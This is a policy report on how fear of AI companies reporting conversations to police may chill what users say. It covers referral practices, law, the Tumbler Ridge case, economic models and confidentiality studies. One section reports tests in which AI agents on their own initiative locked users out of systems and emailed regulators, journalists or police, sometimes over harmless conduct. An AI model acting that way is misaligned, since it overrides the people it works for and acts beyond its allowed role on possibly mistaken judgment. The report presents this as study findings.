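# Chilling effects when users believe AI assistants might inform on them

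## What AI companies and AI models report about users

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, searches or help-seeking because they fear the consequences. The familiar examples involve governments, as when someone avoids a search term because an official might see it. The idea now also applies to AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People use them for work and homework, but also confide worries, grudges, and thoughts of violence or suicide that they may have told nobody else. The companies store these conversations, scan them automatically, let staff read some of them and, in a small number of cases, tell the police.

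A user who knows that AI companies report some conversations may say less, and so miss out on advice or support. Other people may lose something too, because when a person stops talking about a violent plan, nobody has the chance to interrupt it. The case for reporting is that some people who write about killing go on to kill.

A *referral* is when a company passes a user's conversation to the police or another authority on its own initiative, while *compelled disclosure* is when a court or authority demands the conversation. The difference matters, according to *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026), because police who arrive with a warrant already suspect somebody, whereas in a referral the company creates the suspicion itself by applying its own criteria to a conversation no outsider has seen. In an emergency request,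 which falls somewhere between the two, police tell the company that a life is in danger and ask for data, and the company may choose to comply.

### From a chat to a criminal charge

In September 2026 a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, employees reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. She said she had used Claude as a diary, according to the headline of a Cybernews report that Cheon and colleagues cite.

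Her messages went through every possible stage of a referral. OpenAI, a different company, gives the most detailed public description of the middle stages in *Our commitment to community safety*, a notice dated April 28, 2026. OpenAI first screens with software, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with a list of known illegal ones. These tools check both what users write and how they behave.

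Trained employees then review whatever the software flags. They read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern over time, because automated systems, OpenAI acknowledges, can detect a signal without identifying intent or nuance. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, close the account or refer the case for deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for a limited subset of cases. Investigators rate the overall risk against "structured criteria", and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Most cases end well before that, usually with a ban, which users can appeal.

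The purpose of a user's words changes as they move through this process. The user typed them to get a reply, the monitoring software processes them to find risk, and the reviewer reads them to decide what to do about the user. Cheon and colleagues point out that once police have the words, along with account information and possibly the whole conversation, the purpose can shift again, from preventing harm to punishing somebody. They argue that each shift needs its own justification, so a company might be right to warn a sheriff even if a prosecutor would be wrong to build a case on the warning. On the Florida charge, they make the narrower legal point that some threat statutes presuppose that the threat reached another person, or that another person could have seen it. Courts would have to decide separately whether text typed only to an AI qualifies.

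Companies also alert people outside government. An adult ChatGPT user can name a Trusted Contact. If monitoring software and then human reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and OpenAI then does so without sharing any of the chat. Meta alerts parents when a teenager refers to self-harm in a conversation with its assistant, and says it will "err on the side of caution" when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Cheon and colleagues exclude such alerts from their analysis because they lead mainly to care, whereas a police referral can become evidence. This is reasonable for a legal paper, but a teenager deciding what to type may not make that distinction.

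### What US law permits and what it requires

The main American statute is the Stored Communications Act, which governs messages that a provider keeps on its servers. Police obtain the content of these messages mainly by warrant, and a provider may volunteer it only under listed exceptions. The most relevant exception lets a provider give the government communications relating to an emergency if it believes in good faith that the emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury and requires disclosure without delay. Other exceptions cover consent, protection of the provider's own rights or property, and material that the provider came across inadvertently and that appears to relate to a crime.

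The Act permits disclosure but does not require it, so a company that reads a credible murder plan and does nothing has not broken the law's terms. Cheon and colleagues use the Act as a benchmark without settling whether it applies directly to chatbot companies. They cite the legal scholar Theodore Christakis, who observed in 2026 that companies make these decisions privately and at scale, under an emergency framework built for email, and disclose little about their criteria, volumes and error rates.

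A different rule covers child sexual abuse material. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires a provider with actual knowledge of apparent material of this kind to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), whether or not any child is in imminent danger. OpenAI explains in its child safety reporting that a report may contain information about the user and the child, as well as the illegal content itself. NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to law enforcement agencies. In a post of November 16, 2026, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI paired new detection tools with interventions meant to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help.

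An American company is allowed to call the police about a planned shooting, but it is required to report an image of child sexual abuse. A user who has heard only that "they report you" has no reason to know which reports are required and which are optional.

### Tumbler Ridge and the moving threshold

Much of what the public knows about police referrals comes from OpenAI's post *Helping people when they need it most*, published on August 26, 2025. The company said that it routes the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to a small review team, and that if reviewers judge a threat of serious injury to another person to be imminent, it "may refer it to law enforcement". OpenAI said it was not referring cases of suicide or self-harm to the police, out of respect for privacy "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

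In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account whose owner was writing about gun violence. Human reviewers looked at the account, and OpenAI closed it but told no one. In February 2026, the owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI had detected the account, but staff trained on the same policies read the same messages and disagreed about whether the risk was imminent. The Next Web (2026), drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations. Some of them saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting Canadian police. The leadership applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold" and declined to do so.

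OpenAI gave its explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, 2026, from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy. O'Leary (2026) wrote that reviewers in June 2025 "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, to account for users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack but may still pose an imminent risk. Under the new protocol, the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today. OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", which means the work started before the killings.

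O'Leary also disclosed that the killer had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI has a system meant to catch returning violators, but it found the account only after the killer's name became public. The company promised to improve that system, periodically review the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence, and set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.

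OpenAI's April 2026 notice made the flexible criteria public. It also changed the wording for cases of imminent threat from "may refer" in August 2025 to "we notify law enforcement". The notice does not mention the exception for self-harm, but Cheon and colleagues treat the exception as still in force because OpenAI has not withdrawn it.

A lower threshold should catch more people who are planning harm, but it should also produce more false alarms, which are flags or referrals of people who would have harmed nobody. Cheon and colleagues worry that the change leads companies to refer users to police for what they might do rather than for a plan revealed in their conversations. They would generally reserve police referral for imminent risks to an identifiable target, with a narrow exception for conversations that show concrete preparation, such as obtaining a weapon, even without a date or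 a named victim. A human reviewer would have to confirm both an intent to attack and a realistic possibility of carrying it out. Companies would handle other cases with warnings, account restrictions and pointers to counselling.

Legal pressure, however, pushes companies toward reporting users. In April 2026, plaintiffs filed several lawsuits in California over the shooting in British Columbia. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's safety experts judged the shooter's account a credible risk of gun violence and that the company overruled them. A company facing such suits has reason to report doubtful cases, even when doing so intrudes on the user's privacy.

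### Proposals for a duty to report

US law lets AI companies decide whether to report a violent conversation, but some lawyers want to make reporting a duty. Their model is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. Under it, a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which is called a duty to warn or protect. In Lawfare in April 2026, Anat Lior proposed that AI companies could owe a narrow version of this duty, which courts would apply case by case. A year earlier, João Paulo de Mello Barreto had examined statutory duties to monitor and report AI misuse, and wanted any such duty to come with limits on data collection and later use, legal process and independent oversight.

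Canada has gone further toward legislation. In June 2026, the federal government introduced an AI strategy, a privacy bill and a social media ban for children under 16 (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026). Its online safety bill, C-34, also covers chatbots. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and would set up protocols for intervening in crises involving violence, suicide or self-harm (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). A crisis protocol need not involve the police, since it could simply give the user a helpline number. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, told The Canadian Press that the bill's effectiveness would depend on how legislators work out the details.

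Niki Sharma, the attorney general of British Columbia, where the shooting took place, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). On September 29, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the killer, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or something new.

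### How often it happens

OpenAI gave its first figure for a recent quarter on October 30, 2026, writing in a post that it "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). The figure is not broken down by place or outcome. There is also no earlier quarter to compare it with, as Rijo (2026) also notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Readers therefore can't tell from this figure whether the looser criteria raised the number of referrals, or how many of the referrals were false alarms. OpenAI has promised a fuller report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months.

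Some comparisons are still possible, using the company's other counts.

| What OpenAI counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to law enforcement | July–September 2026 | over 200 |
| Government requests for conversation content | January–June 2026 | 146 |
| Government requests for other user data | January–June 2026 | 620 |
| Emergency requests from governments | January–June 2026 | 28 |
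| Reports to NCMEC about child abuse | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |

All the rows except the top one come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. In three months, OpenAI referred more cases to the police on its own initiative than it had received government requests for conversation content in the previous six months. For ChatGPT users, referrals are no longer rare compared with warrants, at least by number of cases.

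The child abuse figure is hundreds of times larger, but it is the number of reports rather than people. OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image, and supplementary reports add to the total.

OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2025) allows it to release data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content and one of ten emergency requests from police.

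Referrals are very rare relative to the number of users. Cheon and colleagues cite an estimate that around a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. That is more than 500 million people, so a little over 200 referrals in a quarter is less than one for every million users. But a chilling effect depends on what people believe will happen to them, and few users could quantify their own risk.

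In the same October post, OpenAI also announced measures less drastic than referral. ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). ChatGPT will also answer more conservatively when recent chats show warning signs, which OpenAI does not define. Bot Mutiny found no count in the post of chats ended, accounts paused or accounts banned. A user whose chat is ended this way might well wonder whether OpenAI will also report them to the police.

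### When the model itself is the informer

In all the cases so far, people at a company decided whether to report the user, and the assistant did not contact anyone. But the system card for Claude Opus 4, the testing report that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, includes results about a model that tried to contact someone itself.

Anthropic's testers placed Claude Opus 4 in staged scenarios where its user was committing egregious wrongdoing. They gave it a command line, which let it run programs and send email, and an instruction along the lines of "take initiative" or "act boldly". The model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. In one published transcript, the model was working inside a fictional drug company when it found falsified clinical trial data and emailed federal regulators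 about it. Anthropic noted that earlier models had also behaved this way, though less readily, and warned that the behaviour could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

An ordinary chat differs from the test conditions because the model has no way to email a regulator and few people tell an assistant to act boldly against wrongdoing. An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks with access to someone's files and email, comes much closer. The staged scenarios also involved conduct such as corporate fraud, whereas company referrals like those in the Florida and Tumbler Ridge cases concern violence. The person with something to fear from the behaviour in the tests would therefore be an employee who gives an agent free access to the company's files.

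Later tests found the same tendency in models other than Claude. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to probe another in invented scenarios, and tried it on 14 models from several developers. Some tried to report conduct that was explicitly harmless, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean. A month later Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* that the rate of reporting varied widely between model families. It rose when the instructions urged the agent to act morally, and fell when the agent had a more complicated task or an obvious alternative to reporting.

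Anthropic has since asked Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. The request appears in the constitution it published in January 2026, which explains how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes would have serious consequences, and that society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. Claude may still object or refuse to continue. Each new model needs its own tests to show how closely it follows the instruction. The instruction also doesn't change the referral system, and Anthropic's staff reported the woman in Florida eight months after it was published.

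### What a user can find out in advance

Cheon and colleagues tried to find out from AI companies' own pages whether the companies would report a user's frightening message. In October 2026 they collected privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and documents on government requests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and analysed 27 of them.

They use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity as their standard, under which a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. They based norms for the new setting on older ones, mainly three sets of American rules that allow someone to break confidentiality to prevent harm: the federal health privacy rules (HIPAA), the emergency exception of the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. From these they developed eight criteria.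 A "required" criterion must be met for a referral to be justified. A "presumptive" one can be set aside only under a narrow exception that the company has published beforehand, and a "recommended" one adds protection but isn't necessary.

| Criterion | Strength | What the six companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI narrows referral to this |
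| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI narrows referral to this |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires one |
| Judgement based on facts, by a human, with the deciding factors published | Required | Only OpenAI states that humans decide; no company publishes the deciding factors |
| Suitable recipient, with self-harm kept away from police | Recommended | Only OpenAI keeps self-harm cases from police |
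| Minimum necessary information | Required | Only Microsoft limits the amount, to "limited information" |
| Separate control over use of the conversation as grounds for punishment | Recommended, for the state | Outside the company review |
| Notice of the criteria and procedure beforehand, and of the referral afterwards | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI describes both criteria and procedure; no company promises notice afterwards |

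OpenAI looks best in this table, but its position depends on which of two documents takes precedence, and OpenAI has not stated which does. Its April 2026 safety notice is narrow, but the privacy policy it updated in September 2026 allows sharing with governments for broader purposes, including protecting the company's rights and property. Cheon and colleagues had to choose between them, and the three evaluators gave precedence to the safety notice, which deals specifically with referral. If the privacy policy took precedence, no company in the table would limit referral to threats to life or physical safety.

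The other companies set looser limits on their own reporting. Anthropic's privacy policy covers serious harm to any person or to property, and its consumer terms reserve "sole discretion". Google and xAI do not specify who would receive a report. In their documents, all the companies except OpenAI leave open the possibility of sending a conversation about suicide to law enforcement. Five of the six companies have a principle of telling users when a government requests their data, but none extends it to referrals that the company starts itself.

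These findings cover published text, and a company's internal practice may be stricter or looser. The three evaluators, who were also the paper's authors, worked independently under shared guidelines. All three agreed on 40 of 48 judgements at first and on 41 in the end, and majority votes settled the rest. They disagreed on severity, advance notice and information minimisation. For every company, all three agreed that no document requires an identifiable target or promises notice after a referral, and those results hold whichever document takes precedence.

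Cheon and colleagues argue that if this silence keeps users from knowing the criteria, even those seeking help may say less. They acknowledge that the evidence for this "is analogical and comes from government surveillance", and they suggest that future surveys test whether knowing about referral policies reduces help-seeking. They also expect that publishing specific criteria may reduce the chill. It plausibly would for people who are venting or writing a crime novel, because they could see that the criteria don't apply to them. But publication would also show someone with a real, half-formed plan what to leave out.

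## Why fear of being reported could change what people say

Whether published criteria would reassure anyone depends on why people keep quiet. Legal scholars have two main explanations. People may fear that the authorities will punish them by mistake, or they may conform to what seems acceptable when somebody could be watching. Economists have asked whether society gains when people can discuss in confidence something they have not yet done.

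### Fear of a mistake

The standard account comes from the legal theorist Frederick Schauer, whose *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) treats chilling as a by-product of deterrence. Schauer accepted that a law against threats should deter threats. His concern was that it can also deter people whose words are lawful but who can't be certain that a court will agree. Rules are imprecise, the people who apply them make errors, and even a defendant who wins has to pay for a defence. Rational speakers have to allow for what Schauer called "the fallibility inherent in the legal process" (quoted in Penney, *Understanding Chilling Effects*, 2022), and some will decide that speaking isn't worth the risk.

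If a conversation is worth *b* to someone, avoiding punishment is worth *s*, and the chance of punishment is *p*, they talk only when *b* is greater than *p* × *s*. Suppose a man values an hour of venting to an assistant at $20 and would pay $10,000 to avoid a visit from the police. He should talk as long as he thinks the chance of a visit is below 1 in 500.

An authority can catch more dangerous people by acting on weaker evidence, but this also raises *p* for everyone who resembles them. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) models this trade-off to work out how much proof a legal system should require. In this model, the best standard depends on how much harm the extra punishments deter and how much useful activity they discourage. OpenAI made a similar choice when it loosened its criteria for imminent risk.

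Fear of a referral could be stronger than fear of a trial because the user gets no hearing before the company decides and may never learn which sentence alarmed the reviewer. The harm also begins when an officer arrives, whether or not a prosecutor files a charge.

### Fitting in while somebody watches

Jonathon Penney agrees with Schauer about uncertainty but not about how people respond to it. Much of the research he reviews suggests that people rarely know the law, seldom weigh costs and benefits as the theory requires, and respond only weakly to the threat of punishment. Penney also interprets his earlier study of Wikipedia traffic as showing that people avoided reading lawful articles, which fear of legal harm can't easily explain.

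Penney's alternative comes from social psychology. In the 1930s Muzafer Sherif sat people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light only seemed to move, so people on their own gave widely varying answers. When they answered aloud in groups of three, their estimates converged, and they kept to the group's figure when Sherif later tested them alone. Penney argues that people who are unsure whether something is allowed likewise look for a norm and follow it, especially when they feel observed. Kaminski and Witnov, in *The Conforming Effect*, add that people under surveillance may shift towards what they see as their group's norms without noticing.

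On this view, a person who fears being reported may keep talking but hide the real problem. A man who fantasises about attacking his manager might still open ChatGPT every evening, but describe the problem as stress at work. The company would see no fall in use, and the assistant would be giving advice about the wrong problem.

Experiments show people adjusting what they say to the audience they expect. In *Conformity and Silence*, Morales and Samahita (2025) asked Americans in 2021 and 2023 for their views on gender and race, and whether they would publish those views online. Participants who knew their views might be published expressed less conservative opinions, and those with progressive views were more willing to publish. But these participants were thinking about a public that might turn on them, while someone typing to an assistant has at most a few unknown reviewers to worry about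 and nobody else's answers to copy.

Penney also expects chilling to grow as a threat becomes more personal. In a survey he published in 2017, a new law on online speech deterred the fewest people, monitoring by a government or an internet company deterred more, and a legal threat addressed to the respondent deterred the most. He drew a "chilling effects curve" from these results and thinks it can predict the size of the effect elsewhere. But the curve rests on three scenarios whose levels of personalisation he assigned himself, and a quadratic curve can pass through any three points. The order of the scenarios is still informative, though it reflects what people said they would do rather than what they did. It suggests that a warning in the middle of a chat would deter more people than a paragraph in a privacy policy.

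The two theories support some of the same remedies. If people mainly fear a mistaken referral, a company can help by publishing narrow criteria for referrals and applying them competently. Penney agrees that openness reduces uncertainty, but he thinks observation can inhibit people even without uncertainty. A user who knows that staff read flagged chats might avoid describing suicidal thoughts, even if the company has promised not to refer such cases to the police.

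### Confidential advice before the act

People consult lawyers both about things they might do and about things they have already done, and Shavell (1998) organises *Legal Advice* around this distinction. Before acting, a client can still change course. Afterwards, the lawyer mostly affects what a court hears, and Kaplow and Shavell (1990) observe in *Legal Advice About Acts Already Committed* that this has no clear effect on how much the court learns.

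Shavell (1988), in *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts*, asked when people seek legal advice before acting, when society should want them to, and whether the law should protect the confidentiality of that advice. The usual argument for protection is that clients who expect their lawyer to repeat what they say may leave out the damaging part or not see a lawyer at all. They may then go ahead without hearing advice that would have changed their plans.

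Confidentiality is worth less to society when the advice helps the client escape the consequences. *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1992) makes a version of this point with a standard economic model of accidents. If people must pay for any harm they cause and courts will determine liability correctly, people buy the socially optimal amount of advice about that liability. But they buy too much advice about which errors the legal system is likely to make, because they gain from the errors and society doesn't.

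Most conversations that worry AI companies take place before any violence, so they resemble the client's first visit more than a confession. Whether society should want them to stay private depends heavily on what the assistant does. If it calms the user, or persuades him to call a friend or a crisis line, society has a reason to keep him talking. Society has no such reason if the assistant supplies a plan of attack, and deterrence has worked if fear of the police stops a user from asking for one.

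The Institute for Law & AI argues that general-purpose AI platforms would probably owe their users less confidentiality than therapists owe patients, so a duty to warn would override less of it. That is a fair point about legal obligations, but people's willingness to confide depends on how private they think the conversation is, and someone can share personal things with a chatbot without asking what the law protects.

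### The demand for proof

Courts have invoked chilling effects far more often than researchers have measured them. *Chill* (Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky, 2026) found that 110 of the 839 US Supreme Court cases that mention speech and the First Amendment also use the word "chill". Legal scholar Suneal Bedi remarks that lawyers treat the effect as self-evident although little or no empirical work has examined it.

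*Speech, intent, and the chilling effect*, by Leslie Kendrick, makes the most careful version of this complaint. Showing that a rule chills speech requires knowing what people would have said without it, which nobody can observe directly. Choosing a remedy also requires guessing what people would say under a different rule. Her main example is defamation. If courts punished every false and damaging statement, people might hesitate to make true ones, so American law excuses some honest mistakes to give speakers "breathing space". Kendrick accepts the reasoning but doubts that anyone has the evidence to say which mistakes the law should excuse.

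She doesn't deny that chilling happens, and writes that rejecting such fears merely because nobody can measure them would be "unsound". Her objection is strongest when someone uses chilling to justify a precise rule. For AI companies, this means that even good evidence of a chill might not show whether a strict test of imminence would silence fewer people than a looser one.

One reply is that a demand for proof can be impossible to meet. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people who objected to the US Army's surveillance of domestic groups told the Supreme Court that it inhibited their speech. The Court refused to rule on the merits, holding that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific objective harm. It reasoned the same way in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), where lawyers and journalists said they had stopped having sensitive conversations by phone because the government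 might be listening. They couldn't show that anyone had intercepted their calls, and the National Security Agency doesn't tell people when it does. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky argue that the Court overlooked the harm the plaintiffs had already suffered by giving up conversations that the Constitution protects. They want courts to treat that loss as an injury in itself.

AI users face the same obstacle to proof, because no major company promises to tell them about a referral. They would also have a harder time in court, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies that call the police on their own initiative. But companies and legislators have to choose some reporting policy before the evidence is complete, and the benefits of reporting are just as hypothetical, since nobody can observe an attack that a referral prevented.

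Another reply is that fear suppresses speech by potential victims as well as by people who might be reported. Norton (2025) notes in *Fear and Free Speech* that people who fear violence from a speaker also say less, and say it differently. A woman whose former partner describes to a chatbot how he would hurt her may feel freer to speak if she knows somebody would warn her.

### Why the true referral rate may matter less

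OpenAI's published count works out to less than one referral per million users each quarter. The man who would tolerate a 1 in 500 risk of being reported would talk freely if he believed that figure and thought it applied to him, but he has several reasons not to rely on it.

The average risk of being reported is calculated across all users, including hundreds of millions who ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets. A man who is about to tell an assistant that he wants to hurt someone needs to know the risk for people who write similar things, and no company publishes that. Suppose 200,000 users a quarter describe wanting to hurt someone and the company reports 200 of them. Their risk is 1 in 1,000, about a thousand times the average. He would still talk if he knew this, but not if he guessed the risk was 1 in 100.

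A user's guess about the risk of being reported probably comes from the news. People hear about arrests but not about the cases where a reviewer reads an angry message and closes the file, so those who follow such stories estimate a higher risk. Many others have never heard that AI companies call the police, so they may think there is no risk, and the policy can't affect what they say.

Vague thresholds make it harder for users to guess what would be reported. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* examines how uncertainty affects people who care only about average outcomes. Such people don't mind extra uncertainty about the chance of detection or the size of a penalty, but uncertainty about where the legal line runs harms them if the authorities concentrate on those who seem furthest over it. AI companies concentrate on the conversations that look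 most dangerous, so even a calm user has reason to dislike an unclear line, and an anxious one will probably stay well back from it.

Some of the vagueness comes from the subject. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* notes that violent language in AI chats is often diffuse and names no target, so it is hard to say when a threat is specific enough. Legislators haven't settled this either. Nearly a dozen US states now require companion chatbots to detect talk of suicide and direct people to help, but none of the laws sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*.

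Companies could remove other sources of doubt themselves. Cheon and colleagues recommend that companies state which document prevails when a safety notice and a privacy policy conflict, and whether the criteria differ between countries. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises a framework that would require chatbot providers to publish and follow a policy on violent planning.

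### When would referral prevent more harm?

Referral could save lives even if it silences some people who would otherwise have talked about their plans, because the police may stop some of those who keep talking. The following model is this report's own, and all its numbers are invented to show how the trade-off works.

This model covers only people who would commit violence if nothing intervened. A share *d*₀ of them tell an assistant about it when there is no referral, and a share *d*₁ when there is. Talking by itself prevents a share *t* of the harm these disclosers would do, because some calm down or accept help. Referral prevents a share *c* of that harm, which takes into account that the software must flag the chat, a reviewer must pass it on, and the police must act in time.

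- Without referral, the share of harm prevented is *d*₀ × *t*.
- With referral, it is *d*₁ × (*c* + (1 − *c*)*t*), because talking can still work on those whom the police don't stop.

Referral therefore prevents more harm only if the proportion of disclosers who keep disclosing once they know about referral, *d*₁/*d*₀, is greater than *t* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*t*).

| Talking prevents (*t*) | Referral prevents (*c*) | *d*₁/*d*₀ must exceed | Referral backfires if more than this share fall silent |
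|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.27 | 73% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.53 | 47% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.71 | 29% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.85 | 15% |

Suppose 1,000 people would each commit an attack, and 500 of them would confide in an assistant if it were safe, but only 300 would do so despite referral. If conversation alone prevents 10% of the attacks planned by those who confide, and referral prevents 30% of the rest, referral raises the number of attacks prevented from 50 to 111. If those rates are instead 20% and 10%, referral lowers the number from 100 to 84. The loss of candour is the same in both cases, so a study showing that referral makes people say less would not settle whether referral is a mistake. Nobody knows these rates for AI assistants, although researchers have tried to estimate the overall effect of *Tarasoff* duties on homicide.

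The people who stop disclosing may also be the most dangerous. Someone with a detailed plan has the most to lose from a police visit, and may read the policy more closely than someone in a rage. Suppose 50 of the 500 disclosers would each injure five people and the other 450 would each injure one. If only the 50 withdraw, 90% of disclosers remain, but they account for only 450 of the 700 injuries, or 64%. That is below the 0.71 in the table, so referral now does more harm than good. It is also possible that the most dangerous people are the least likely to stop disclosing, since violent people can be impulsive or careless. The Tumbler Ridge killer returned to ChatGPT despite a ban, though a ban gives a user less to fear than a call to the police.

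Some of those who leave will go elsewhere (*displacement*), perhaps to a company with a looser policy or to a model on their own computer whose conversations nobody else can read. In the example where referral lowered the number of attacks prevented from 100 to 84, 200 people had stopped confiding in the assistant. If all of them move to a service that is just as good at calming people down, it prevents 40 more attacks and the total rises to 124, which is better than with no referral. If the new service has no effect, the total stays at 84. If it encourages them or helps them plan, the total falls further. Displacement is a strong objection to referral only if the alternatives are worse at handling violent users.

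The model also leaves out everyone who would never have hurt anybody. Suppose a million people have frightening thoughts they would not act on, and 5% of them stop discussing those thoughts for fear of referral. Then 50,000 people lose a place to talk. In the more favourable example, where referral prevents 61 additional attacks, that is about 820 people for each attack prevented. Many would accept that exchange if the 50,000 lose only a little comfort, but it looks much worse if some of them were suicidal and had told nobody else.

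### How many flags would be wrong

Harmless people are also hurt by false alarms, and even good software can produce many false alarms. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence. Its software detects 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 990 planners and 99,999 harmless people. Only about 1% of the flags are correct, because the software checks 100,000 people for every planner.

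ChatGPT is larger than the service in the example. According to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), OpenAI set up an internal channel called AutoInvestigator in 2025 to alert staff to worrying activity among its 800 million weekly users. At the same rates as in the example, a service of that size would produce about 800,000 false flags.

Human reviewers are meant to remove most of these. If they pass on 90% of the real planners and only 1% of the harmless people, the 100 million users in the example yield 891 correct referrals and about 1,000 false ones, so more than half of the people reported would still be harmless. Stricter reviewers might pass on 50% of the planners and 0.1% of the rest. Then 83% of referrals would be correct, but half of the detected planners would go unreported, which lowers *c*. If *c* fell from 30% to 15% while talking still prevented 10%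 of the harm, referral would backfire once 57% of disclosers fell silent, instead of 73%.

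## Experiments on confidentiality warnings in counselling, medicine and surveys

Whether referral backfires depends partly on how many people stop confiding once they know about it. Doctors, psychologists and survey researchers have studied a similar reaction since the 1970s by varying what they tell people about confidentiality before asking them personal questions.

### A doctor's promise to teenagers

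*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford and colleagues, 1997) reports a randomised trial with 562 adolescents at three suburban high schools in California. Each adolescent listened to one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised to keep everything confidential in the first, promised confidentiality with conditions in the second, and didn't mention it in the third. The adolescents then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor and whether they would come back.

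Of the adolescents who heard a doctor promise confidentiality, with or without exceptions, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. They were also more willing to see the doctor again (67% compared with 53%). This figure was 72% when the promise was unconditional and 62% when the doctor mentioned exceptions.

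The evidence for an effect on willingness to return is stronger than the evidence for an effect on disclosure. Ford and colleagues report a P value of 0.02 for disclosure, but a simple test on the two percentages gives about 0.09, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. By the same test, chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one in willingness to return.

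An AI company that reports some of its users can't honestly promise unconditional confidentiality, so it must choose between a conditional promise and silence. In this trial the conditional promise did better than silence, by 62% to 53%, but each group had fewer than 200 adolescents, so the difference could be due to chance. Silence may also mean something different to an AI user. A teenager whose doctor doesn't mention confidentiality may already worry that the doctor will tell a parent, whereas someone who has never heard of AI companies calling the police has no such worry, and a conditional promise could be their first hint that companies report users.

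These adolescents weren't patients and heard the doctor only on tape, so the trial measured what they said they would do rather than what they did. *A Matter of Trust*, a paper on treating young people with mental disorders, concludes from other research that even brief conversations about confidentiality appear to make adolescents more willing to raise sensitive topics with mental health providers. It also cites a finding that most adolescents had never had such a conversation with their provider.

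### Counselling warnings that reduced disclosure

Counselling researchers have often measured disclosure directly, by asking people personal questions and scoring the answers. Woods and McNamara (1980), in *Confidentiality*, interviewed 60 undergraduates individually, using 20 questions that raters had already graded for intimacy. One group heard that the interviewer would keep everything strictly confidential. Another heard that other researchers would have access to the answers and that a summary might go into the student's university file. A third heard nothing about confidentiality. Students who heard the warning disclosed less than either other group, and what they disclosed was less intimate.

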